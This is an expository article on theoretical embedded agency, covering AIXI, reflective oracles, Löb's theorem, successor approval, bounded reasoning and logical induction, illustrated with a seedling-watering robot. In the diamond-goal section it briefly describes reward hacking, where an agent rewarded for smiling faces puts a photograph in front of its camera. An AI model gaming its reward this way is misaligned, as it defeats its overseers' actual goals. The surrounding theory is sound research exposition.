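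Suppose only two programs could be producing the seedling robot's morning readings. Program A is 10 bits long and gives "dry" a probability of 0.5 every morning. Program B is 13 bits long and gives it 0.9. A starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight of B, and each dry reading multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Dry readings in a row | Weight of B relative to A | Probability of B | Forecast for "dry" tomorrow |
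|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the observations come from a computable probability distribution, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Even if no program is right, the probability that the robot gives to a whole series of readings is at least 1/9 of what B gives, however long the series gets, because B starts with a probability of 1/9.

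Hutter added the choice of actions in 2000 in a model called AIXI. AIXI feeds every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps, into every program on its list. For each sequence, it averages the total rewards across the programs, using each program's weight, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

### Why AIXI is not on its own list

AIXI's list contains only computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable. Weighing the programs on the list exactly requires knowing which of them will ever produce another observation, and no algorithm can determine this for every program because the halting problem is undecidable. A world containing AIXI would therefore behave in ways that no program can reproduce, so no program on the list describes it.

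A longer list does not help. We could lengthen it by giving the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will halt. With the right oracle, a machine can compute Solomonoff's original forecasts. But Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the machines on the longer list still cannot compute the best predictor for that list, and that the same happens with every stronger oracle of this kind.

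Restricting the agent to a shorter list of programs also fails. Soares considers an agent that looks only at programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between observations. If there are a thousand such programs and t is a million, the agent may need a billion steps to run them all. A program that models the agent's world must also compute the agent, so it needs at least as many steps and is left off the list. The agent would therefore, in Soares's words, "assign zero probability to its own existence".

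The programs AIXI uses to model its environment receive its actions only as inputs. Nothing in those programs corresponds to AIXI's own code, so AIXI cannot predict what would happen if that code changed.

### When every hypothesis is false

An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it usually has to learn using hypotheses that are all false. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs may then swing back and forth forever.

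For example, suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses: that each reading is dry with probability 0.9, and that each is dry with probability 0.1. In fact, each reading is dry with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each dry reading multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each wet reading divides them by 9. Once there have been three more dry readings than wet ones, the odds are 729 to 1. But over a long series, the count of wet readings will overtake the count of dry ones and fall behind again many times, so the robot will later be just as sure of the other hypothesis. On most mornings it forecasts a dry reading with a probability of about 90% or about 10%, although the correct probability is always 50%.

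The robot's predictions are still never much worse than those of the better of its two hypotheses, but both hypotheses predict badly. AIXI has a stronger guarantee because its list of hypotheses includes every computable predictor, but the guarantee covers only its predictions. The existing proofs that AIXI or a close variant acts well assume that the true world is on the list, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows how well AIXI acts when it isn't.

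### Finding oneself in the world

Soares describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Computing produces heat, so an agent that tries for all ten may end up with none. AIXI's framework cannot represent this game, because its worlds respond only to the agent's actions, not to how much it computes before acting.

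Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that this game is a poor example, because a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs would learn from experience which ones heat it up. He prefers a version in which the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent did not choose. AIXI would never learn to expect these, because it plans its own actions and does not predict them. His reply to the original game works if starting a calculation counts as an action, but that requires deciding where the agent ends and the world begins, which was Soares's difficulty.

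An agent with a perfect description of the world may still not know which part of it is the agent itself. If a greenhouse contains two identical robots, neither can work out from a complete map alone which one it is. Each robot also needs a link between the map and its own experience, such as "the robot whose camera shows a red pot is me". Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal to store such links separately, as "bridging hypotheses" between what an agent knows about itself and what it believes about the universe, but they are not sure that this is the right structure.

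### Trays, roots and grains of soil

No agent can track every atom in a greenhouse, so the robot needs models at several levels of detail. A coarse model might predict that a minute of pumping wets the soil in a tray. A finer model, which includes the shape of the soil, might predict that very dry soil has shrunk away from the sides of the tray, so the water will run down the gap and miss the roots. The robot has to decide when the finer model is worth the extra computing, how to translate between the two, and whether a contradiction like this one is a harmless approximation error or a sign that one of the models needs correcting. According to Demski and Garrabrant, ordinary probability theory does not explain any of this very well.

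### Counting diamonds after a change of physics

Changing models is harder when the agent's goal is defined in terms of the old model. Soares imagines an agent that should produce as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's best model of the world may be a program in which nothing is labeled as an atom. To judge a plan, the agent has to work out which parts of the program correspond to atoms. If it later switches to a model based on quantum mechanics, it has to do this again, and some things in the new model will correspond to atoms only roughly. A successor with a better model of physics than its parent faces the same task, even if it inherits the goal word for word.

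AIXI avoids the problem because its reward is part of what it observes. But an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video input may find it easiest to put a photograph in front of the camera. Soares concludes that we have to judge an agent by what happens in the world, so we still need a way to find diamonds in a program.

### Taking $5 when $10 is on offer

An agent also has to predict the results of actions it will not take, so that it can reject them for good reasons. AIXI does this by feeding each possible action into the programs that model its environment. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its action is a fact about that world. If it works out that it will not take a certain action, it cannot consistently imagine what would have happened if it had.

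Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent, A, that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The world pays A whichever amount it takes. A knows its own program and the world's, and it decides as follows:

- It spends a set time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes $5, it gets x, and if A takes $10, it gets y".
- If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5.
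- Otherwise it takes $10.

If the search is long enough, A always takes $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take $10. Let P be the sentence "if A takes $5, it gets $5, and if A takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A finds a proof, and since $5 is more than $0, it takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5 for taking $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and A does not take $10.
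4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. A's theory can prove line 4, which has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P.
6. A finds the proof and takes $5.

A's logic is correct. P is true, and A's theory may be sound, so even a parent that had solved the problem of trusting its successor's proofs could approve a successor that makes this choice.

The error comes from using "if, then" to compare actions. "If A takes $10, it gets $0" is false only if A takes $10 and gets some other amount, so it is true if A never takes $10. A needs to know how much it would get for taking the $10, which the world's rule determines whatever A does. Similarly, if the seedling robot never loads a certain program, then "if the robot loads it, every seedling dies" and "if the robot loads it, every seedling lives" are both true in logic. A robot that proved the first sentence before the second could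 reject a good rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares's verifier avoids this problem because its designers gave it a function EU(*o*, *a*) that has a value for every action, including those the agent does not take. Demski and Garrabrant would say that the designers had already solved most of the problem by writing utility as a function of the action, which separates the agent from the rest of the world and allows any action to be substituted. An agent inside the world cannot observe such a function.

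One obvious repair is for A to search proofs from shortest to longest and accept the first comparison it proves. In this simple world it would then take $10, because the genuine comparison has a very short proof. But if we replace the world with a program that pays the same amounts in a more roundabout way, the genuine comparison's proof gets longer, while the misleading one's hardly does.

Another idea is to make A unsure of its own action, for example because a cosmic ray might hit its circuits. The sentence about the other action then has some content, but it can mislead A. If A turns right only when its circuits are damaged, it will expect turning right to go badly, because in every such case it is also malfunctioning.

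The agent could also learn what each action does by occasionally taking it at random. This often works, but an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can judge character perfectly. A theft that comes from a rare random impulse may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy will not get the job. People seem to take the $10 without this trouble, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they don't yet understand how.

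### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

An agent that includes itself in its model faces a further problem if its predictions affect what they predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road still under construction when the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs have a similar problem, because neither program ever finishes.

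In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether any program, including one that uses the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

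The last rule prevents contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 50%, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If the probability were below 50%, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 50%, with the oracle answering yes half the time and no the other half. Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle similarly handles the sentence about its own 30% probability by leaving a little uncertainty at the boundary.

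The oracle assigns every program output probabilities that add up to 1, even if the program may never finish. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign the output 1 any fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and give the remainder to 0.

We can now build a version of AIXI whose list contains all programs that use the oracle. This agent, reflective AIXI, is such a program, so worlds that contain it are on the list. It can also learn about other agents of its own kind. Learning about such agents is a long-standing difficulty in game theory, called the grain of truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the details.

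The rules do not always determine the answer, though. If a program outputs 1 whenever the oracle predicts it will, the probability of a 1 could consistently be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of oracle determines that probability. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses this kind of influence in systems that publish predictions. When someone acts on a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. The proposed system therefore gives a self-consistent set of estimates, which shrinks to a single number when the prediction does not affect the outcome.

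### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

A simpler approach drops the oracle and lets AIXI's ordinary programs predict its actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers had mostly assumed it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Joint AIXI's own past actions count as evidence about the world, because programs that predicted them well gain weight.

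Joint AIXI is still uncomputable, so its actions come from a process that isn't on its list. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Their test world has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. A person would see the pattern after a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor infinitely often assigns the correct reward a probability well below 1. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

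The failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions by looking at the predictor's forecasts, and on the resulting sequence being one that no program could produce. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

The second is that the predictor sets aside some probability for the series ending. For example, it might give the correct reward 0.6, the wrong one almost nothing, and the end of the series 0.4. If we rescale the forecasts so that the probabilities of the two rewards add up to 1, the correct one gets nearly all of it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whoever chooses the actions, as long as the interaction goes on forever. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

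They regard reflective AIXI as the better solution, because its actions come from a process on its own list and there is no need to treat them as if an adversary chose them. They are less convinced by the most extreme version of Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded agent, which they think assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Universes with the agent inside

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction much further. Its agents consider universes instead of environments. A universe is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, including whatever other agents do. The agent gives more weight to shorter programs and updates the weights as AIXI does.

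If the true universe is on the list, the agent's forecasts of what it will see and do converge to the true probabilities. Getting the true universe onto the list is hard because that universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on the list. If we work out how an agent with a given list would act and add the universe containing that agent, the longer list changes the agent's forecasts and therefore its actions, so the universe we added may no longer be the true one.

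Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers questions about the forecasts of a single predictor. That predictor weighs all the programs that use the oracle, so it forecasts things that depend on its own forecasts. A reflective oracle redistributes the probability of never finishing among the other outcomes, but the inductor does not.

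All agents that use the inductor must start with the same weights, and they can query it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Soares shows how a fixed horizon can lead to bad choices. In his example, an agent that presses a button loses 1 point immediately, gains 10 points h steps later, and loses 100 points on the step after that. AIXI with a horizon of h steps presses the button forever, because the 100-point loss is always just beyond its horizon when it decides whether to press.

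Self-prediction also changes how agents deal with each other. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $5. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will refuse, because refusing earns more whichever choice the other makes. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability r expects 3r dollars from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) dollars from refusing, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

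The designers do not have to build in this expectation. A universe with two copies of one agent takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent initially gives the first kind more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with weights of this type, the agent's beliefs always contain some connection between its policy and its surroundings. Whether that leads it to cooperate depends on how strong the connection is, and an agent that overestimates its resemblance to the others could lose badly.

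The main result about behaviour is that such agents converge to something close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if the true universe is on each agent's list and a further technical condition holds. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs.

That is weaker than it may seem, because Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is such an equilibrium under some beliefs. A robot convinced that any new program will kill its seedlings never loads one, so it never finds out that it is wrong. The agent that took the $5 was stuck in the same way, although it had a proof rather than just a probability.

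### Whether to trust oneself to swim

Wyeth studies a similar agent that predicts its own actions with a reflective oracle and plans only one step ahead. It doesn't assume that it will control its later actions, so it can learn that something sometimes interferes with them. Its predictor gives every finite history a probability above zero, so the agent can also calculate the value of an action it is very unlikely to take. How good these calculations are when the probability is extremely small is an open question.

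An agent that is unsure of its own later actions can be too cautious. For example, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it is more than 90% sure that it will then choose to swim. It may never jump, and so never learn that it would have been fine. An agent that planned the whole trip in advance would decide to jump and swim, but it would also assume that nothing could interfere with its later actions.

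Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will go on deciding by the same rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not normally take. Demski and colleagues had to assume that a very similar underestimate does not occur when they proved that a robot has no reason to lock in its later responses.

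### Learning a rule without a model of everything else

The robot can often manage with a hypothesis about only part of the world. It may be enough to know that the soil reads "wet" after watering at least 80% of the time, even if the robot cannot predict the weather or the owner's actions. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot model their whole world, allows such partial hypotheses. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, the host gives the example of someone who sees one bit a day and has a hypothesis about the even days but none about the odd ones.

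Kusum proves that a version of Solomonoff's predictor with a reflective oracle can learn rules of this kind. A rule sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit, and the limits may depend on the whole history so far. Where the rule doesn't constrain the next bit, the limits are 0 and 1. The rule must be computable, but the rest of the world need not be. In any world that obeys the rule, the predictor's forecasts move towards the permitted range with probability 1.

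The proof compares the predictor with a second program that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If the world follows the rule, each such correction improves the second program's expected score. But the second program uses the oracle, so it is on the predictor's list, and the predictor's score can fall behind it by at most a fixed amount in total. The corrections must therefore shrink towards zero. This argument does not work for Solomonoff's original predictor, because a program that copied its forecasts would not be on its list.

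Kusum's theorem also limits the number of errors. If the length of the rule and a constant that depends on the predictor add up to 30 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most 30 × ln 2 / (2 × 0.1²), or about 1,040. A robot that took one reading a day might need nearly three years to make that many errors.

This predictor learns the rule "the reward equals the action", on which joint AIXI failed, no matter who chooses the actions. It also learns rules that involve chance. Whether Solomonoff's ordinary predictor does so is an open question, even when its forecasts are rescaled. But the theorem covers only forecasts along the history that actually occurs. If the robot never loads a new program, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can predict what would happen if it did.

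### How close these agents are to a computer

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits Meulemans and colleagues with solving two of AIXI's problems: it cannot model itself as part of its environment, and it cannot model other agents like itself. This seems right for agents with unlimited computing power. All the agents in this line of work are still uncomputable, including AIXI, joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Kusum's predictor is also uncomputable.

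Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, a program can guess whether another program will halt by running it and answering "no" until it halts, and "yes" from then on. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the limit-computability result to programs with any finite number of possible outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Wyeth and Hutter infer that reflective AIXI could be approximated by a procedure that improves the longer it runs, which nobody has shown for the exact version of AIXI.

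A robot that must water its seedlings today cannot wait an unknown time for guesses to settle. Unlimited computing power also removes one of the main reasons for an agent to rewrite itself, since an agent that already works out every consequence of its beliefs gains nothing from a faster program. Wyeth and Hutter count this as a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

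## Reasoning with limited time and memory

The seedlings keep drying out while the robot searches for a better way to water them. Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and verifier don't account for this delay, because EU(*o*, *a*) compares actions as if the agent could take any of them immediately. After three days of search, the robot may find a valid proof that a new program would have saved most of the tray, but by then the plants are dead. The Gödel machine does account for the delay, because its utility function includes the time it spends searching.

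### When to stop looking

Suppose that each second spent searching for a better program reduces the robot's utility by 1 unit, and that finding one adds 30 units. The chance that the search has succeeded is 0.5 after 10 seconds and 0.6 after 20. If the robot decides in advance to search for 10 seconds, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 units. If it decides to search for 20, it can expect 0.6 × 30 − 20 = −2, which is worse than not searching.

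The robot can also reconsider after 10 seconds. If it has found nothing by then, its chance of success in the next 10 seconds is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives an expected gain of 6 units. It has a 0.8 chance of searching for the full 10 seconds and finding nothing, so the time spent searching would lose it at least 8 units on average, even if it stops as soon as it succeeds. The robot should give up, even though a better program may exist and may be provably better. If its model ignored the loss from searching, the robot could learn only that the program would be worth having.

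In many models, the agent and the world take turns, which hides the time the agent spends computing. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, point out that in Hutter's framework one side effectively stops while the other computes, and the agent cannot tell whether its latest observation took a second or a billion years to arrive. In their own framework, both sides run at the same time, and each reads the other's latest output in every cycle. An agent can spend many cycles on a calculation, but its last output keeps acting on the world in the meantime. For example, if the robot's last command was to pump, the pump runs until the robot finishes thinking.

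Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish adaptation (finding a better action for the same situation) from self-improvement (finding the same action sooner). In models where the agent and the world take turns, a program that reaches the same decision in half the time scores no better than the old one, so these models leave out an obvious reason for an agent to rewrite itself.

They judge an agent by its loss, the difference between its score in an environment and the best score that any agent gets there. A "Gödel agent", in their terms, is one whose worst loss is as small as possible. For example, imagine one greenhouse where the soil dries slowly and another where it dries fast, and three programs with these scores:

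| Program | Slow greenhouse | Fast greenhouse | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans carefully before acting | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Follows a simple rule | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Follows the rule while it plans | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Of these three programs, the Gödel agent is the one that acts on a rule while it plans. In each greenhouse, another program does better, but not by much.

In a preliminary simulation with 500 random environments, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 100,000 random agents for each number of internal states, a measure of an agent's memory. More states lowered the worst loss, but the gain from each added state eventually shrank. Some of that decline may come from the method, since 100,000 draws cover a smaller share of the possible agents as the number of states grows.

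### Maximising, settling and replacing

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compared three rules that an agent with limited resources might use to choose its next program.

A maximiser takes the best program available. But a robot that has examined a thousand programs cannot rule out that the next one is better, and examining them all may take longer than the seedlings live. It could choose the best program found so far, but it would still need a way to decide when to stop searching.

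A robot that uses a threshold stops searching at the first program that exceeds it. The agent in the coin example follows this rule when it takes an action only if it expects to gain more than $20. The rule takes little computation, and it makes successors easier to approve, because a successor that takes only actions above the threshold keeps its parent above the threshold too.

A bad lottery may just meet the threshold. Suppose the robot requires an expected survival rate of 60%. A program with a 60% chance of saving every seedling and a 40% chance of killing them all passes. A program that reliably saves 90% of them also passes, but the robot has no reason to prefer it and takes whichever it finds first. If the designers raise the threshold to 85%, the lottery fails, but in a bad week every program may fail, and then the robot will do nothing.

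An agent can instead keep its present program until it finds a better one. Nobody has to set a threshold in advance, and the agent never knowingly gets worse. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate how this rule can go wrong with an asteroid that will kill everyone if the agent keeps its present program. The agent would accept a program that saves 1,000 people and lets everyone else die, because that is better than the present one.

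Now suppose another day of search has a 50% chance of finding a way to deflect the asteroid in time. With eight billion people on Earth, the extra day would save about four billion lives on average. The agent overlooks this because it compares 1,000 survivors with none. The successor can keep looking for something better, so replacing the program need not be final, but it is if saving the 1,000 people uses up the only rocket.

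The agent would avoid this mistake if it compared switching to the new program with searching further. The Gödel machine makes that comparison, but it has to prove the result, which is very hard. An agent with limited time and memory could instead estimate how much it would gain by searching further.

### Predicting the value of more computing power

Hibbard proposed in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) that the agent should learn this estimate from its own record. The agent cannot get the estimate by working out what it would conclude with a faster processor, because it doesn't have that processor yet.

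He starts with the usual equations for planning. A history *h* is a list of past actions and observations, u(*h*) is its utility, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The probability of observation *o* after history *h* and action *a* is ρ(*o* | *ha*). The value of a history and the value of an action are then:

v(*h*) = u(*h*) + γ × max v(*ha*), over all actions *a*

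v(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × v(*hao*), summed over all observations *o*

To evaluate one action, the agent has to consider every observation that might follow, then every action it might take after each of those, and so on. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, looking 20 steps ahead involves 4^20 sequences, or about a trillion.

Hibbard's self-modelling agent looks back instead. At time *t*, it calculates what each earlier action, taken at time *i*, has turned out to be worth:

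ov(*i*) = [ u(*h*ᵢ) + γ u(*h*ᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(*t*−*i*) u(*h*ₜ) ] / (1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1))

For example, suppose γ is 0.5, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 of the seedlings were alive on the three days after the robot changed its watering schedule. The discounted sum is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.225. Dividing by 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 gives 1.4, the same total the robot would get if 0.7 of the seedlings were alive every day forever. The division lets the robot compare a recent action with one that has had longer to show its effects.

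The agent attaches these values to its observations, which gives it an extended history *h′*. It then looks for the program *q* that best explains the extended history:

*q* = argmax P(*h′* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|)

Here P(*h′* | *q*) is the probability that *q* assigns to the extended history, and |*q*| is the length of *q* in bits. AIXI weights programs the same way, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one instead of averaging over all of them.

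Because the extended history contains the agent's own values, the best program has to predict those as well as the sensor readings. The agent uses it to predict the value *r* that will follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

v(*ha*) = Σ P(value = *r* | *h′*, *a*) × *r*

One of the actions may be to install a faster processor. Suppose the model predicts that installing it will yield a value of 1.6 with probability 0.75 and 1.2 with probability 0.25, for an expected value of 1.5. If watering now has an expected value of 1.4, the robot installs the processor. It relies on what followed earlier upgrades and does not simulate any decisions of its faster self.

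Hibbard uses chess as an example. Ferreira found in 2013 that a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, depends in a roughly regular way on its search depth. Suppose a program has gained 80 points from each of its last few increases in depth. Without playing any games at the greater depth, it can predict that one more increase will add about 80 points, which by the Elo formula means scoring 61% against its present self.

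Chess is a favourable case because search depth is a single quantity that the program has varied before. A robot considering an entirely new planning method has no such record. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) offers a partial answer. Shorter models are more likely to be selected, so the agent will tend to explain its own upgrades and those of other agents in the same way, and can learn from theirs. But if the owner has always upgraded the robot's processor in spring, when seedlings do well anyway, the robot may wrongly attribute the effect of the sunlight to the upgrade.

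Hibbard acknowledges that the computing needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent can only approximate it. He compares the design to DeepMind's Atari player, a system that learned to predict its future scores from experience. The robot still has to decide how much time to spend improving its model of itself.

### A universe of 10^120 bits

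Hibbard restricts models to programs with fixed amounts of memory, no recursive functions, and loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. Every such program eventually stops, which removes one source of endless computation and avoids the halting problem.

Hibbard argues that an agent could treat its logic in the same way. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, so it has a finite number of possible states. For a given limit on size, there are also finitely many agent programs, histories and utility functions. A statement about every state is then a very long list of statements, one for each state, joined by "and", and the agent can settle it by checking each one. The resulting theory is consistent and complete, and a program can decide every question in it. It doesn't include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural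 numbers. Hibbard concludes that agents can use this theory to avoid the problems that Löb's theorem caused for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

He is right about the logic. Löb's theorem applies to theories that can describe their own proofs and construct the self-referring sentence L, and a theory about a fixed finite set of objects need not be able to do either. But no agent inside the universe could do the checking. A memory of only 400 bits, or 50 bytes, has 2^400 possible states, about 2.6 × 10^120. The universe does not have enough bits to list them. An agent could go through them one at a time with a counter, but at a billion states a second this would take about 10^104 years.

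Mathematicians usually cover large numbers of cases without checking each one. For example, we can prove that a program sorts every list correctly by showing that it sorts a list of one item, and that if it sorts every list of *n* items, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1. The proof may take a page, and it covers lists of any length. But it uses induction on the natural numbers, a central part of Peano arithmetic. If an agent gives up arithmetic to avoid Löb's theorem, it loses many of the short proofs that would have made its reasoning feasible with limited time and memory.

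In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) repeats the case for using only finite sets, which do make his definitions computable in principle. In the 2014 paper, he also suggests that inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than the logical ones. This seems right, but limits on memory and speed also prevent an agent from using the finite theory as he describes.

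### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real verifier will reject or never finish reading a proof that is too long. An agent that keeps arithmetic in its formal system might therefore try to avoid the theorem's consequences by limiting the length of its proofs.

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* why Löb's original theorem does not carry over directly to programs that consider only proofs of limited length. His example is FairBot, a program that can read another program's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Suppose FairBot meets a copy of itself and both consider only proofs of at most 10^100 characters. We can tell from the code that if there is a proof within that limit that FairBot cooperates with its copy, it will do so. Löb's theorem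 requires the stronger premise that a proof of any length would be enough. We cannot prove this from the code, because FairBot never checks longer proofs.

Critch (2016) proves a version that needs only the weaker premise. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of length at most *k*. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the theory proves:

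for every *k*, □_f(*k*) p(*k*) → p(*k*)

Then there is some number *k̂* such that the theory also proves p(*k*) for every *k* above *k̂*.

For FairBot, p(*k*) is the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", and f(*k*) is *k*. The premise follows from the code, so for every large enough limit there is a proof that the two copies cooperate. Critch reports in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that they do cooperate when the limit is large. Earlier programs achieved cooperation by checking whether the other program was identical to them, which fails if the two differ in any detail. FairBot only needs a proof that the other program will cooperate.

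The same theorem creates a problem for a parent that wants to approve successors with limited verifiers. Here p(*k*) means "the action proposed to the successor with limit *k* is harmless". The parent wants a general argument that whenever such a successor finds a short enough proof that an action is harmless, the action is harmless. If the parent's theory contained that argument, it would also prove that every action proposed to a successor with a large enough limit is harmless. That could be false, because the suggester might propose watering the seedlings with bleach every time, so a sound theory cannot contain the argument.

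The parent can still handle one particular limit on proof length. For example, it could check every string up to that length and confirm that none is a proof of something false. For proofs of up to 400 bits, this again means checking more than 10^120 strings. A cleverer proof of the same fact might be far shorter, but the parent would need a new one each time the limit increased.

*Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (Stevens, 2016) objected to an early version of this work. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also fit structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If *k̂* were one of these, the theorem would not apply to any program we could run, because every real program has an ordinary limit. The objection does not seem decisive, because *k̂* belongs to a theorem about the formal theory, and anyone who takes that theorem to be about ordinary numbers gets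 an ordinary *k̂*, though it could still be very large. A later version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), published in the Journal of Symbolic Logic, presents the result as applying to theorem provers and formal verification software.

Critch's theorem requires a proof system that can represent computable functions. Hibbard gives up that ability along with arithmetic, so the theorem does not refute his argument. His argument would help an agent with enough time and memory to check every case, but existing provers work much more like the agents Critch's theorem covers, which reason with arithmetic and stop searching at a fixed proof length.

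### Prices for unproved sentences

A robot that gives up its search after 10 seconds still has to act, and it would help to know how likely the unproved claim is. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logical sense of "if, then". Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the robot would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

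Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with one based on a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 40 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 40%. Every day the reasoner publishes new prices, while a slow, separate process adds newly proved theorems to a list.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and its trades must change continuously as prices change. We value the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that obeys the rules of "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems listed so far true. The trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments while its possible profits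 grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the robot receives a new control program every day, built from a template that ensures it never swaps two actions. Each proof of this takes 30 days. If the robot always priced "today's program never swaps two actions" at 20 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and make 80 cents on each when the proof arrived. The trader would never have more than about $6 at risk, the price of the 30 shares still waiting for a proof, but its profits would grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach $1 for these sentences. Eventually the robot will be nearly certain about each new program on the day it arrives, 30 days before the proof.

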